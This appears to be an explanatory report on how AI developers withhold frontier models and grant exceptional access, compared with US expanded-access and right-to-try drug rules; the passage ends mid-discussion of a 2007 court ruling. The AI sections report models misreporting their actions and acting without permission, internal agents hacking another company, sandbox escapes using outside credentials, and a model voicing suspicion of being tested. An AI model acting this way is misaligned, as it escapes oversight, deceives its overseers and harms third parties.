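# Exceptional access to withheld frontier AI systems for researchers and affected people

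## What is withheld, and what exceptional access means

A withheld system is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that its developer keeps from the public for safety reasons. Exceptional access is permission for a named person, team or organisation to use or study such a system while it stays closed to everyone else. Both became common in the AI industry during 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the leading American developers, each withheld advanced models and let some outsiders use models that the public could not.

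People who still lack access include virologists, engineers who defend hospital networks, researchers who test whether AI systems are safe, and patients who hope a stronger model might help with their disease. The question is whether developers should give some of them access anyway, by what criteria, and who should decide.

Safeguards are the refusals, monitoring and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) that block or limit a model's answers in risky areas. A developer can loosen them for one customer and keep them for the rest, so a model can be public while the version with looser safeguards is withheld from most users.

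### Four forms of withholding

The simplest way to withhold a model is to let only chosen partners use it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it, for cybersecurity only, to organisations that maintain important software, about 50 of them according to Nature's *Too dangerous to release*. The company added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had not required this restriction. Anthropic used its own judgement both in restricting the model and in choosing the partners. OpenAI had set an early precedent with GPT-2, releasing a cut-down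 version in February 2019 for fear of misuse and the full model that November.

Google similarly said on 30 September 2026 that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first outside users were cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as a limited access program for governments and trusted partners. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that these defenders and Google's internal teams would receive a version without cyber guardrails. Developers, companies and consumers would get Argon later, with guardrails that Google was still adjusting, but the plan included no wider release of the version without them.

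A developer can also release one model in two versions, one public and one restricted. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When those safeguards block a request, a less capable model, called a fallback, answers instead. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a trusted access program, a developer's standing scheme for vetting applicants and giving them a less restricted model.

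The twin offers little extra outside the blocked fields. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. The applicant here wants a filter removed, and an astronomer whose questions never trigger it would gain almost nothing. Less guarded twins are probably more common than the product names suggest. Mythos Preview also had one, a "helpful only" version without any safeguards, which Anthropic used for some of its risk tests.

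OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. News came on 28 September that the company had scrapped the release after internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing hard tasks without human help, which gave people a reason to want access to it. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes this as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, and reports that OpenAI said it would concentrate on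 making later models safer.

The broadest measure is Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models, the most capable of their generation, until it can improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause on 30 November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage but conflates the pause with a separate decision in the same essay to delay training the next model from November to January. Scripps News distinguishes the two. The distinction matters because nobody can have exceptional access to a model that does not exist yet. The release pause delays launches that Anthropic had already planned, and it has no set end date. Because it covers only *general* release, it leaves open whether vetted users may have the new models sooner.

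Some models are withheld only briefly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June 2026, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. An applicant who wants a stronger general assistant can often wait for the public version. Waiting helps a virologist or a penetration tester (someone paid to attack a client's systems and report the holes) less, because the public version blocks work in their field.

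### The grounds, and what each asks of an exception

Developers and governments have withheld systems because people might misuse them, the models themselves behave unsafely, someone might steal them, or a government sees a threat to national security. Several of these reasons can apply to one model. An exception must meet different requirements for each, and a vetting scheme designed around misuse can miss the others entirely.

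Developers usually withhold access to prevent misuse. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 has safeguards because its abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry could help someone mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build bioweapons. Much of the work in these fields is dual-use, meaning it can protect people or harm them. For example, a search for software flaws can help a defender patch them or an attacker exploit them. Because the danger depends so much on the user's intent, vetting users can reduce it considerably. A developer can ask who the applicant is, what the work is for and which institution will take responsibility for it, then unblock only the field concerned. Vetting cannot guarantee that only approved people get access. Nature mentions reports of unauthorised access to Mythos when only chosen partners were supposed to have it.

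Vetting users does not fix an unreliable model. A well-qualified, well-meaning oncologist given access to GPT-6.1 Astra would still have had a model that sometimes misreported what it had done, and would probably have been less able than OpenAI's engineers to notice. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. A person with exceptional access is neither an employee nor an ordinary customer, so it is not obvious which standard should apply.

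Keeping such a model private does not contain the problem either. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. Mint reported that many of the publicly known incidents of this kind involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. The Hugging Face hack is an example of third-party risk, which is possible harm to people who neither asked for access nor agreed to it, and it happened without any malicious user.

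An exception for an unreliable model therefore depends on containment: a sealed computing environment, close monitoring, and a person who approves each consequential action. It also depends on how bad the behaviour is, which developers can measure to some extent. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping, so these are not rates for everyday work. The improvement is large, but Help Net Security also reports that the newest version voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

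Theft concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever copies them has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei gave tighter security around the weights as one purpose of the training delay. This reason for withholding a model hardly applies to most applicants, because they would send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights. It becomes serious when an applicant wants a copy on their own machines, and then the security of those machines matters more than the applicant's good character. Someone can also copy a model more slowly by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation, so even remote access calls for some monitoring of how much a user extracts.

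A government can restrict access to a system without the developer's consent. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the authorities had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 before then.

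That was exceptional access in the full sense, and the government granted it. No vetting by Anthropic could have replaced the government's consent. The episode also shows that one ground has little to do with another. Approving a firm because it is American and works in security does not resolve any questions about the model, Mythos 5, which went outside its sandbox in 39% of Anthropic's scenarios.

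### Using a model and studying it

People ask for exceptional access for two reasons. Some want to use the model for their own work, such as finding flaws in a hospital's software or planning an experiment on a virus. Others want to study the model itself, for example to measure what it can do, see whether it deceives its users, or look for ways around its safeguards. Anthropic granted both kinds of access to Mythos Preview at the same time. Its partners used the model for cyber defence, while outside groups, some of them government organisations, tested it for risks including cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation.

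The reasons for withholding a model apply differently to scientists who want to use it and researchers who want to study it. Deception in GPT-6.1 Astra is a strong reason not to let a scientist rely on it for a long analysis. But it makes the model valuable to a researcher who studies deception, who can examine a highly capable model that failed its developer's alignment tests (tests of whether it does what people intend) and compare it with its better-behaved predecessor. The risk of theft is a stronger objection to giving access to researchers who study the model. Remote use doesn't expose the weights, but some of the most informative studies examine the model's internal workings or a version with every safeguard off, which requires more access than an ordinary user ever gets.

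The benefits also go to different people. A company that uses a withheld model to fix its own code helps itself and its customers. A study can change what the developer does for everyone, including whether it releases the model, but only if the researchers are free to report what they find. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by giving outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, what Amodei calls "employee-like access", as Johnson reports.

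The line between using a model for work and studying the model is not always clear. A security engineer who tests how many known flaws a model finds in old software is doing useful work and also measuring the model. In such cases, the conditions on access should depend on whether the applicant will produce a patched program or a finding about the model.

### Who asks

Life scientists ask for exceptional access because safeguards against biological weapons also stop legitimate research, and Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks. Cyber defenders have been the most successful at getting access so far. Mythos Preview and Argon both went to them first so that they could find flaws before attackers did. Safety researchers mostly want to study withheld systems, but the developer whose model they want to criticise is usually the one who grants them access.

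The last group is affected people, who have no research role but whose health, safety or livelihood could depend on what a withheld system can do. A patient with a rare cancer is the clearest example. Anthropic invites security teams and life sciences researchers to apply to its verification programs, and Google built Fairwind for governments and trusted partners, but a patient belongs to none of these groups. Affected people would normally want to use a model rather than study it, often through a doctor or scientist who could apply in their place.

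For all of them, much depends on the capability gap, which is how much better the withheld system is than the best one the applicant can already use. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, rediscovered 81.3%. Anthropic had disabled the safeguards on Opus for the test, so these results can understate the gap for a defender without approval, who gets Opus with its safeguards on. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, the answer comes from the older Opus 4.8. Companies on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan have better access. Help Net Security reports that even outside the verification program, they can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

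### The medical comparison and its terms

Medicine is the natural comparison because people who cannot easily wait have long asked for early access to medical products that an authority is withholding on safety grounds. Medicine also has decades of written rules, court rulings and recorded outcomes, which AI developers do not have.

An investigational drug is a medicine that is still being tested and that the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has not approved for sale. Testing in people usually has three phases before approval. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and is used to find a safe dose and identify the main side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and provides the first real evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment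 in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients, who are assigned to one or the other at random. A phase 4 may follow approval, to detect harms that are rarer or take longer to appear.

Most drugs that enter phase 1 trials are never approved. A patient who asks for one at that stage is asking for a drug whose dangers doctors have barely begun to learn and whose benefit nobody has shown. AI testing has no comparable set of agreed stages. Anthropic held a 24-hour internal alignment review before staff could widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, which it had not done for any earlier model.

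An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research or treatment with unapproved products to protect the participants and patients. US rules require at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement after a doctor or researcher has explained the known risks, the unknowns and the alternatives. In the United States, patients outside a trial can get an investigational drug mainly through expanded access, also called compassionate use, or through right to try. Expanded access requires the FDA's permission. Right to try is a federal law that makes some investigational drugs available without it.

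## US expanded access to unapproved medicines

The main purpose of expanded access is to treat a patient with a serious disease, whereas researchers run clinical trials mainly to learn about a drug. Patients got such treatment only informally until 1987, when the FDA first added expanded access to its regulations. The agency issued the present rules in 2009 (FDA, 2009).

Five parties normally have to agree before treatment begins: the patient, a doctor, the company that makes the drug, the FDA and an institutional review board (IRB). Most of the written rules concern the FDA and the IRB. The company has more power than either, because nobody can overrule it if it refuses.

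### One request from start to finish

A patient with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, may have tried every approved drug and be too ill to qualify for a trial. A licensed doctor must apply for her, and first asks the company developing a promising drug to supply it.

If the company agrees, it sends the doctor a letter of authorization. The company has usually already filed an investigational new drug application (IND), which allows it to test the drug in people. The IND describes how the company makes the drug, its chemistry and what toxicity studies have found. The letter lets the FDA consult the IND when it reviews the doctor's request, although the doctor may never see the file. Few doctors could supply all of this information themselves, but under the FDA's current guidance, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026), they must do so if the company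 withholds the letter.

The doctor then completes Form FDA 3926 and attaches the letter. The form is a page and a half long, and the FDA estimates that it takes 45 minutes, including gathering the information but not corresponding with the company and the IRB. The company can instead add the patient to its own IND through a treatment plan called a protocol. The FDA prefers this because it keeps all the records of one drug together, but in its experience doctors submit most single-patient requests.

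A new application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency allows treatment sooner or imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops treatment or a trial from going ahead. A request therefore succeeds unless the FDA acts to block it. The agency seldom takes the full 30 days, and the median time for non-emergency requests at its drug centre has been four days.

The IRB also reviews the request. Approval normally requires a meeting with most members present, which can delay a patient's treatment for weeks. A doctor can ask the FDA to waive the meeting by ticking a box on the form, and the chair or one designated member can then approve the request alone. Doctors at institutions without an IRB can use an independent one, sometimes at extra cost to the patient.

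Treatment can begin once the patient has consented. The FDA generally authorises one course of fixed length, though it can permit longer treatment for a chronic disease. The doctor who files the application also takes on duties that usually belong to a drug company, including keeping records of the drug and reporting harm. The doctor must report serious and unexpected reactions within 7 or 15 days, depending on the reaction, according to *Reporting Requirements for Single-Patient EA* by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA. When treatment ends, the FDA must receive a written summary of the results, including any adverse effects.

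### The tests a request must meet

The tests for expanded access are in two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Under 21 CFR 312.305, which applies to programs of every size, the patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory alternative. "Immediately life-threatening" means that death is reasonably likely within months, or that premature death is likely without early treatment. A serious disease need not be fatal, but it must substantially affect daily life. It can come and go as long as it keeps returning.

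The FDA must also find that the potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and that those risks are not unreasonable for the disease being treated. This test does not require proof that the drug works. It allows far more risk for a patient with weeks to live than for one with a painful but stable condition.

The remaining general test is that expanded access must not interfere with starting, running or finishing the trials that could lead to approval, or otherwise compromise the drug's development. It is therefore generally for patients who can't join a trial because they don't meet its criteria or live too far away. If anyone could have the drug on request, few patients would accept the chance of a placebo, and researchers might never find out whether the drug worked. The FDA considers large programs the most likely to cause this problem, but for a rare disease, even a series of single-patient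 requests can take too many people away from a trial.

For a single patient, 21 CFR 312.310 also requires the doctor to determine that the probable risk from the drug is no greater than that from the disease, and the FDA to determine that the patient cannot get the drug through another trial or program.

The doctor and the FDA both assess risk because they have different information. The doctor knows the patient, while the FDA may know more about the drug than the doctor or even the company does. The FDA usually cannot share the details because most of what companies file is confidential, so it can refuse a request that the doctor thinks is reasonable without fully explaining why. It can also refuse one patient after allowing another with the same disease, for example because the second patient has another illness, a trial has opened nearby, or a new safety problem has been found.

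Only the rule about trials protects people other than the patient, and it protects them from losing evidence, not from physical harm. That makes sense for most medicines, which endanger only the person who takes them. Pig-organ transplants are an exception because they might pass an animal infection to the public. A developer deciding whether to unlock a model's biology or hacking abilities would worry most about harm to other people, and the US rules include no test for that.

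### Larger programs and emergencies

The FDA recognises three sizes of program. The general tests apply to all three, and the FDA requires more evidence as the number of patients who would take the drug increases.

| Program | What it requires beyond the general tests | Earliest start outside an emergency, once the IRB approves |
|---|---|---|
| Single patient | Probable risk from the drug no greater than from the disease; no other way for the patient to get it | 30 days after the FDA receives a new application, or sooner with its permission; no wait for a protocol under an existing IND |
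| Intermediate | Enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about the same size; early clinical evidence of benefit, or at least a plausible effect on the body | Same as for a single patient |
| Treatment | A controlled trial under way to support approval, or all trials finished and the company actively seeking approval; stronger evidence than for an intermediate program | 30 days after the FDA receives either a new application or a protocol, or sooner with its permission |

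Whether a program counts as intermediate or treatment depends on the number of patients, with no fixed cutoff, and on the drug's stage of development. If the company isn't seeking approval of the drug for the patients' disease, even a large program normally stays in the intermediate category. Treatment programs often cover the months between the last trial and approval, when there is much more evidence about the drug and little testing left for expanded access to disrupt.

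A treatment program must also meet an evidence standard that depends on the severity of the disease. For a serious disease, the FDA requires sufficient clinical evidence that the drug is safe and effective. For an immediately life-threatening disease, it requires only a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that the drug may work and would not expose patients to an unreasonable and significant risk.

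The emergency route is for patients who need treatment within hours, or before the next business day if the FDA's offices are closed. The doctor phones the FDA, and treatment can begin as soon as an official agrees. The doctor must then submit a written application within 15 working days. If there was no time for IRB review, the doctor must also notify the IRB within 5 working days of starting treatment. A second emergency use of the same drug at the same institution would normally need IRB approval in advance, but the FDA does not intend to refuse it merely because there was no time to get that approval.

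Emergency patients can skip the paperwork and the wait, but they still need the FDA's permission and the company's agreement. The FDA can give permission by phone within hours only because it and the company already have most of the relevant information on file.

### What consent must contain, and what it cannot do

The FDA treats expanded access as a clinical investigation under 21 CFR part 50, so the part's consent rules for research apply, even in emergencies, unless one of its exceptions applies. Section 50.25 requires the doctor to explain that the drug is experimental, what the treatment involves, how long it will last, the foreseeable risks, the possible benefits and the alternatives. The form must also cover the confidentiality of records, any compensation or care available after an injury, and whom to contact with questions. It must state that the patient can refuse or stop without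 losing any benefits they are otherwise entitled to.

Section 50.20 bars language that makes patients give up their legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. A desperate patient therefore cannot sign away the right to sue for negligence in exchange for the drug. A parent or guardian must give permission for a child. If the IRB decides the child is capable of agreeing, the doctor must also ask the child, and silence does not count as agreement.

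The FDA's model form for single patients warns that the patient may improve, stay the same or get worse, that the drug may have unknown side effects, and that insurance may not cover every cost. One sample clause says that the FDA may tell the doctor to stop treatment because of confidential information that the doctor does not have. Patients who sign the form accept that they won't learn everything relevant to their safety.

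Consent is necessary because the patient bears the physical risk and may reasonably decide that a small chance of benefit is not worth months of infusions and hospital visits. But consent is never enough on its own, because neither the patient nor their doctor may read the file containing the evidence, so the FDA has to assess it for them. The patient also cannot consent for future patients, who would lose the results of a trial that failed to recruit. Even fully informed consent does not oblige the company to supply the drug.

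### How often the FDA agrees

The FDA rarely refuses expanded access requests. In fiscal year 2023 it received 2,398 requests for drugs and biological products and allowed 2,362 (98.5%), according to the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. About 98% of the requests were for single patients. Annual totals from 2019 to 2023 ranged from about 2,000 to 2,600, except in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic raised the total above 9,400. Many of that year's requests were for convalescent plasma, a blood product from people who had recovered from COVID-19.

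Earlier figures are similar. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted nearly 5,800 requests from 2012 to 2015, of which the FDA allowed 99%. Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA studied requests to the agency's drug centre over the ten years to the end of 2014. According to slides published by the National Academies, the centre received 10,939 requests, including 8,922 new applications, and 99.3% of the new applications went ahead. The centre denied 38 emergency applications, most often because the case was not an emergency. It put 24 non-emergency applications for single patients on hold and later let 10 of them proceed.

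The overall rate varies by type of product. The FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies, allowed 352 of 376 requests (about 94%) in 2023, according to the FDA's *CBER Expanded Access Submission Receipt Reports*. The drug centre allowed more than 99%. In one earlier year, the biologics centre let only 52 of 123 new non-emergency applications for single patients proceed. The tables don't include reasons, but the usual 99% may not apply to a patient who asks for an experimental cell therapy.

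Despite this high approval rate, the FDA's review is more than a formality. *Ten-Year Experience for the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, Part 2* (Jarow, Lemery and colleagues, 2017) examined what the review does for patients' safety. It reports that the FDA required changes to about 11% of applications before treatment could begin, including changes to the dose, safety monitoring and consent form.

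Critics of the program interpret the 99% differently. *Dead On Arrival Report* (2016), published by the Goldwater Institute, an advocacy group that campaigned for right-to-try laws, argued that the process was so complicated and costly that most patients never filed a request. The FDA has since made the process easier by introducing the shorter form that same year and later allowing a single IRB member to approve a request. But the objection that patients drop out before filing still holds, because the FDA counts only the requests it receives.

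Most of those requests come from patients whose doctor was willing to apply and whose drug's manufacturer had already agreed to provide it. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Unapproved Drugs* notes that manufacturers, unlike the FDA, do not report how many requests they receive, so nobody can calculate what share of all patients seeking a drug get it. The 99% figure is good evidence that the FDA seldom blocks a request that a company supports, but it is almost no evidence of how often companies refuse.

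### Why the company decides

The FDA states that it "cannot compel a sponsor to provide expanded access to its drug." The sponsor is usually the manufacturer. Even if the FDA judges a request medically sound, the patient can't get the drug through expanded access unless the company agrees to supply it.

The most famous refusal came in March 2014. Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old, had a life-threatening adenovirus infection after a bone marrow transplant, and his doctors wanted to treat him with brincidofovir, an experimental antiviral made by Chimerix, a small American company. Chimerix refused, arguing that handling individual requests would take money and staff away from the trials needed for approval and so delay the drug for everyone else. The Hardy family's appeal spread quickly on social media and then on television. Within days, Chimerix and the FDA agreed on a new trial for 20 patients,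 with Hardy as the first.

He recovered from the infection, and BioCentury's *Scaling compassion* (2015) credits the campaign with saving his life. That may be right, but one recovery is not enough evidence of what the drug did. The case is better evidence of how access worked. Chimerix changed its mind under public pressure, without an order from the FDA. The solution was also fairer than a private exception, since it opened places for other patients and produced data. Still, other children with the same infection had been in the same position a week earlier, without any publicity.

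In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which requires a company developing a drug for a serious disease to publish its expanded access policy, but does not require it to supply the drug. The policy must include contact details, the procedure for making a request, the general criteria for judging it and the expected time to acknowledge it. It must also link to any public trial record that shows whether expanded access is available. The company must publish the policy by the start of the first phase 2 or phase 3 study or, if earlier, 15 days after the drug receives one of the FDA's designations for faster development.

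A published policy gives doctors a starting point, though it doesn't guarantee access. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Begin Your Search* page is a directory of company policies. One company listed there, A2 Biotherapeutics, gives a time frame of five business days. A published standard also makes it easier to challenge a company that treats similar patients differently. AI developers could publish the same information about withheld models without revealing anything about how to misuse them.

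Companies have several reasons to refuse, and some are hard to answer. One is limited supply, since a company may have made only enough of a drug for its trials, and biological products can take a long time to manufacture. Giving away doses that a trial needs delays evidence that many more patients depend on. The FDA prohibits interference with trials for the same reason, so here the company's interest and the public's largely coincide.

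Cost and staff time are also constraints, especially for a company with no product on sale. *Expanded Access INDs*, from the trade publication Pink Sheet, cites accounts by GSK, Stealth BioTherapeutics and Blueprint Medicines of excessive costs and difficulty getting doctors to take part. FDA rules let companies charge for some of their costs, but this shifts the expense to patients, whose insurers may not cover it.

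Liability seems a weaker reason. The regulatory news service RAPS reported on a study that found no product liability lawsuits arising from expanded access. Companies may have settled some claims privately, and a consent form does not shield them from liability for negligence. But expanded access has existed for decades, and if there had been many claims, some would probably have reached the courts.

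The most disputed reason is the fear that a bad outcome will damage the drug's chances of approval. *FDA Wants to Make Expanded Access Easier*, from the rare-disease patient organisation Global Genes, explains that patients who get a drug this way are often sicker than those in trials and may be taking it for a different disease. If one of them dies, it may be hard to tell whether the drug was responsible, and a safety concern can end a program that investors have put a lot of money into.

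Adverse events in expanded access seldom seem to disrupt a drug's development. Over the ten years that Jarow's team studied, they led to full or partial holds on 2 of 1,033 drug development programs, and both holds were temporary. The FDA now says that it does not intend to refuse approval or impose a hold based solely on one adverse event in expanded access, and that it knows of no case in which such an event prevented approval. Its position was less clear in 2017, when GAO found that only one of the documents the agency used to explain the program to manufacturers mentioned how it would use adverse event data. Some companies said the uncertainty affected their decisions.

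Clearer guidance may not remove companies' concerns about holds. The FDA Law Blog's *GAO Provides Report Card on FDA's Expanded Access Program* argued that a responsible company must take even a rare hold into account. A hold in 0.2% of programs is a small risk for a large company with dozens of drugs, but a single hold could ruin a company with only one. The 1,033 programs may also be safer than average, since companies with the riskiest drugs could have refused to take part.

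Companies get little in return for the risk. The FDA says that expanded access has contributed safety information to a drug's label in very few cases. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs*, a review of 398 programs in a public registry, found that only 2% had posted results there. It also found that the FDA had approved 76% of the drugs involved, which suggests that patients mostly got drugs with good prospects. That doesn't show that the patients benefited, and outsiders have few published results to judge by.

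Drug companies and AI developers can both refuse access to a product, but AI developers usually have more power to grant it. Chimerix could refuse Hardy on its own, but it would have needed the FDA's permission to treat him. When Anthropic or Google chooses partners for a withheld model, it usually decides both whether to supply the model and whether the risk is acceptable.

### An independent committee for one scarce drug

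Companies that agree to supply a scarce drug still have to choose between patients. BMJ's *A Novel Approach to Compassionate Use Allocation* (2018), a blog post from the group that ran the committee, describes pressure on whoever decides, both from executives seeking a drug for their own relatives and from celebrities and politicians. Social media posts that portray companies as greedy and indifferent add to this pressure.

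In 2015 Janssen, the pharmaceutical arm of Johnson & Johnson, asked medical ethicists at New York University (NYU) for help. It was developing daratumumab, a multiple myeloma drug that had done well in early trials and was in very short supply. NYU set up the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC). Its ten members, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Poland and Lebanon, included doctors, ethicists and patient representatives. The chair was the ethicist Arthur Caplan, who had advised on allocating donor organs and had consulted with the head of Chimerix during the Hardy dispute. He and his deputy had no vote and received no pay, according to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*. Johnson & Johnson paid for the staff and organisation.

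Janssen screened the requests first. It told patients who had not tried every approved drug to do so, referred those eligible for a trial to one, and denied requests where it considered the risk unacceptable. The rest went to CompAC, which promised a recommendation within five business days, or within 24 hours in an emergency. Staff removed the names of the patient and doctor, the country, and the patient's race, ethnicity and gender from each request. Three members voted each week: one with medical expertise, one ethicist and one patient representative. Their identities stayed secret until the day before the meeting so that nobody could lobby them.

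The committee rejected a lottery because it would have ignored differences in how likely patients were to benefit, and a first-come, first-served queue because it would have favoured patients with well-informed doctors. Members asked whether the drug was likely to harm the patient, whether there was evidence that it might help, and whether the patient was strong enough to benefit for a reasonable time. If they still had to choose between similar patients because the drug was scarce, they could consider a large difference in age, sole responsibility for dependents, past participation in a trial or an unusually long burden of illness. They refused to consider jobs, income or marital status. At the worst point of the shortage, they sometimes held back a dose in case a more promising patient applied the following week.

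Janssen made the final decisions but consistently followed CompAC's advice. At first, the committee could only vote yes or no. Twice it voted no but said it would agree if it had certain further information. Janssen obtained the information and supplied the drug, and CompAC then added a third option, to ask for more details. The FDA approved daratumumab in November 2015, six months after the pilot began, and the shortage for individual requests soon eased.

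*A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use* (Caplan, Bateman-House and Waldstreicher, 2019) called the pilot a success and a model for the industry. *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years* (MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan) adds that an outside firm found the pilot's assessments of requests equitable. All of these accounts come from people at NYU or Johnson & Johnson. Some critics suspected that the company was handing off responsibility for unpopular decisions, and others suspected that NYU was lending its name to a commercial product. Johnson & Johnson now reviews most requests itself and asks CompAC for help with unusual ones. The committee also advises on the access plan for each new drug.

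The pilot showed that a company can get quick, independent advice and follow it, but not whether the committee picked the right patients. CompAC repeatedly asked what had happened to the people it recommended, but Janssen could tell it only how many had requested more of the drug, a rough sign of how many were still alive. The committee also wanted to hear from patients directly and put a space on the form for their own words, but it received none. Doctors usually pasted in the medical history instead.

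Hiding patients' names worked because a patient's identity does not affect whether a cancer drug will help. A developer that withholds a model for fear of misuse has to know who is applying, so hiding names would not work there. A committee on AI access could still keep its voting members secret until the last moment and judge each case by fixed criteria.

CompAC had little control over who applied. When it later unblinded some of its decisions to check for bias, it found that a relatively small number of doctors had made most of the requests, and that the number varied greatly between countries. Its members suspected that other doctors either did not know about the program or could not manage an English-only application process.

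## Right to try in the courts and in statute

Under expanded access, the FDA can stop a willing company from treating a willing patient. Campaigners for a right to try argue that the agency should not have that power when the patient is dying, has run out of approved treatments and accepts the risk. After failing to persuade the courts to find such a right in the US Constitution, they persuaded legislatures to create one by statute.

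### The claim in court

Abigail Burroughs had head and neck cancer, and conventional treatment had failed. She campaigned for access to two experimental drugs, Erbitux and Iressa, but did not meet the entry criteria for their trials and died waiting, according to Fierce Biotech's *Abigail Alliance v. Von Eschenbach*. The FDA later approved Erbitux for head and neck cancer and Iressa for lung cancer. Her father, Frank Burroughs, founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters.

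In 2003 the Alliance asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to terminally ill patients after phase 1 trials. The Alliance accepted that patients with other options should wait for fuller evidence, but argued that the delay could be fatal for its own members. The FDA refused, saying that most experimental cancer drugs can be lethally toxic and that the proposal gave little weight to knowing a drug's likely benefits and dangers before selling it. The Alliance sued, and a district court dismissed the case in 2004.

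The Alliance relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court has interpreted this clause to protect some rights that the Constitution does not list. Under the test in *Washington v. Glucksberg*, a 1997 case about assisted suicide, claimants must describe the right carefully and show that it is deeply rooted in American history and essential to liberty. If they succeed, the government may limit the right only by a rule narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Otherwise, it needs only a rational basis for its rule, which it nearly always has.

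In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2006), a D.C. Circuit panel sided with the Alliance by two to one. Judge Rogers, who wrote the opinion, based the right on self-preservation. The common law has long excused people who damage another's property to save a life, as when passengers throw cargo off a ship in danger. It also holds people liable if they deliberately prevent a rescue. Drug regulation was much younger. Companies did not have to test new drugs for safety until 1938 or prove that they worked until 1962. Even now, doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has never assessed.

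Rogers also relied on *Cruzan*, a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court recognised an interest in refusing life-sustaining treatment. Rogers reasoned that a patient who is allowed to make a choice that will cause her death must also be allowed to take a risk that might prolong her life.

The ruling covered only mentally competent, terminally ill adults who had no approved options and wanted a drug that had passed phase 1. The panel sent the case back to the district court, where the FDA could still try to justify its policy, so the ruling did not itself give these patients the drug.

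### The reversal and the dissent

The full D.C. Circuit set the panel's decision aside, reheard the case, and ruled eight to two against the Alliance in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007). Judge Griffith, who had dissented from the panel's ruling, wrote for the majority.

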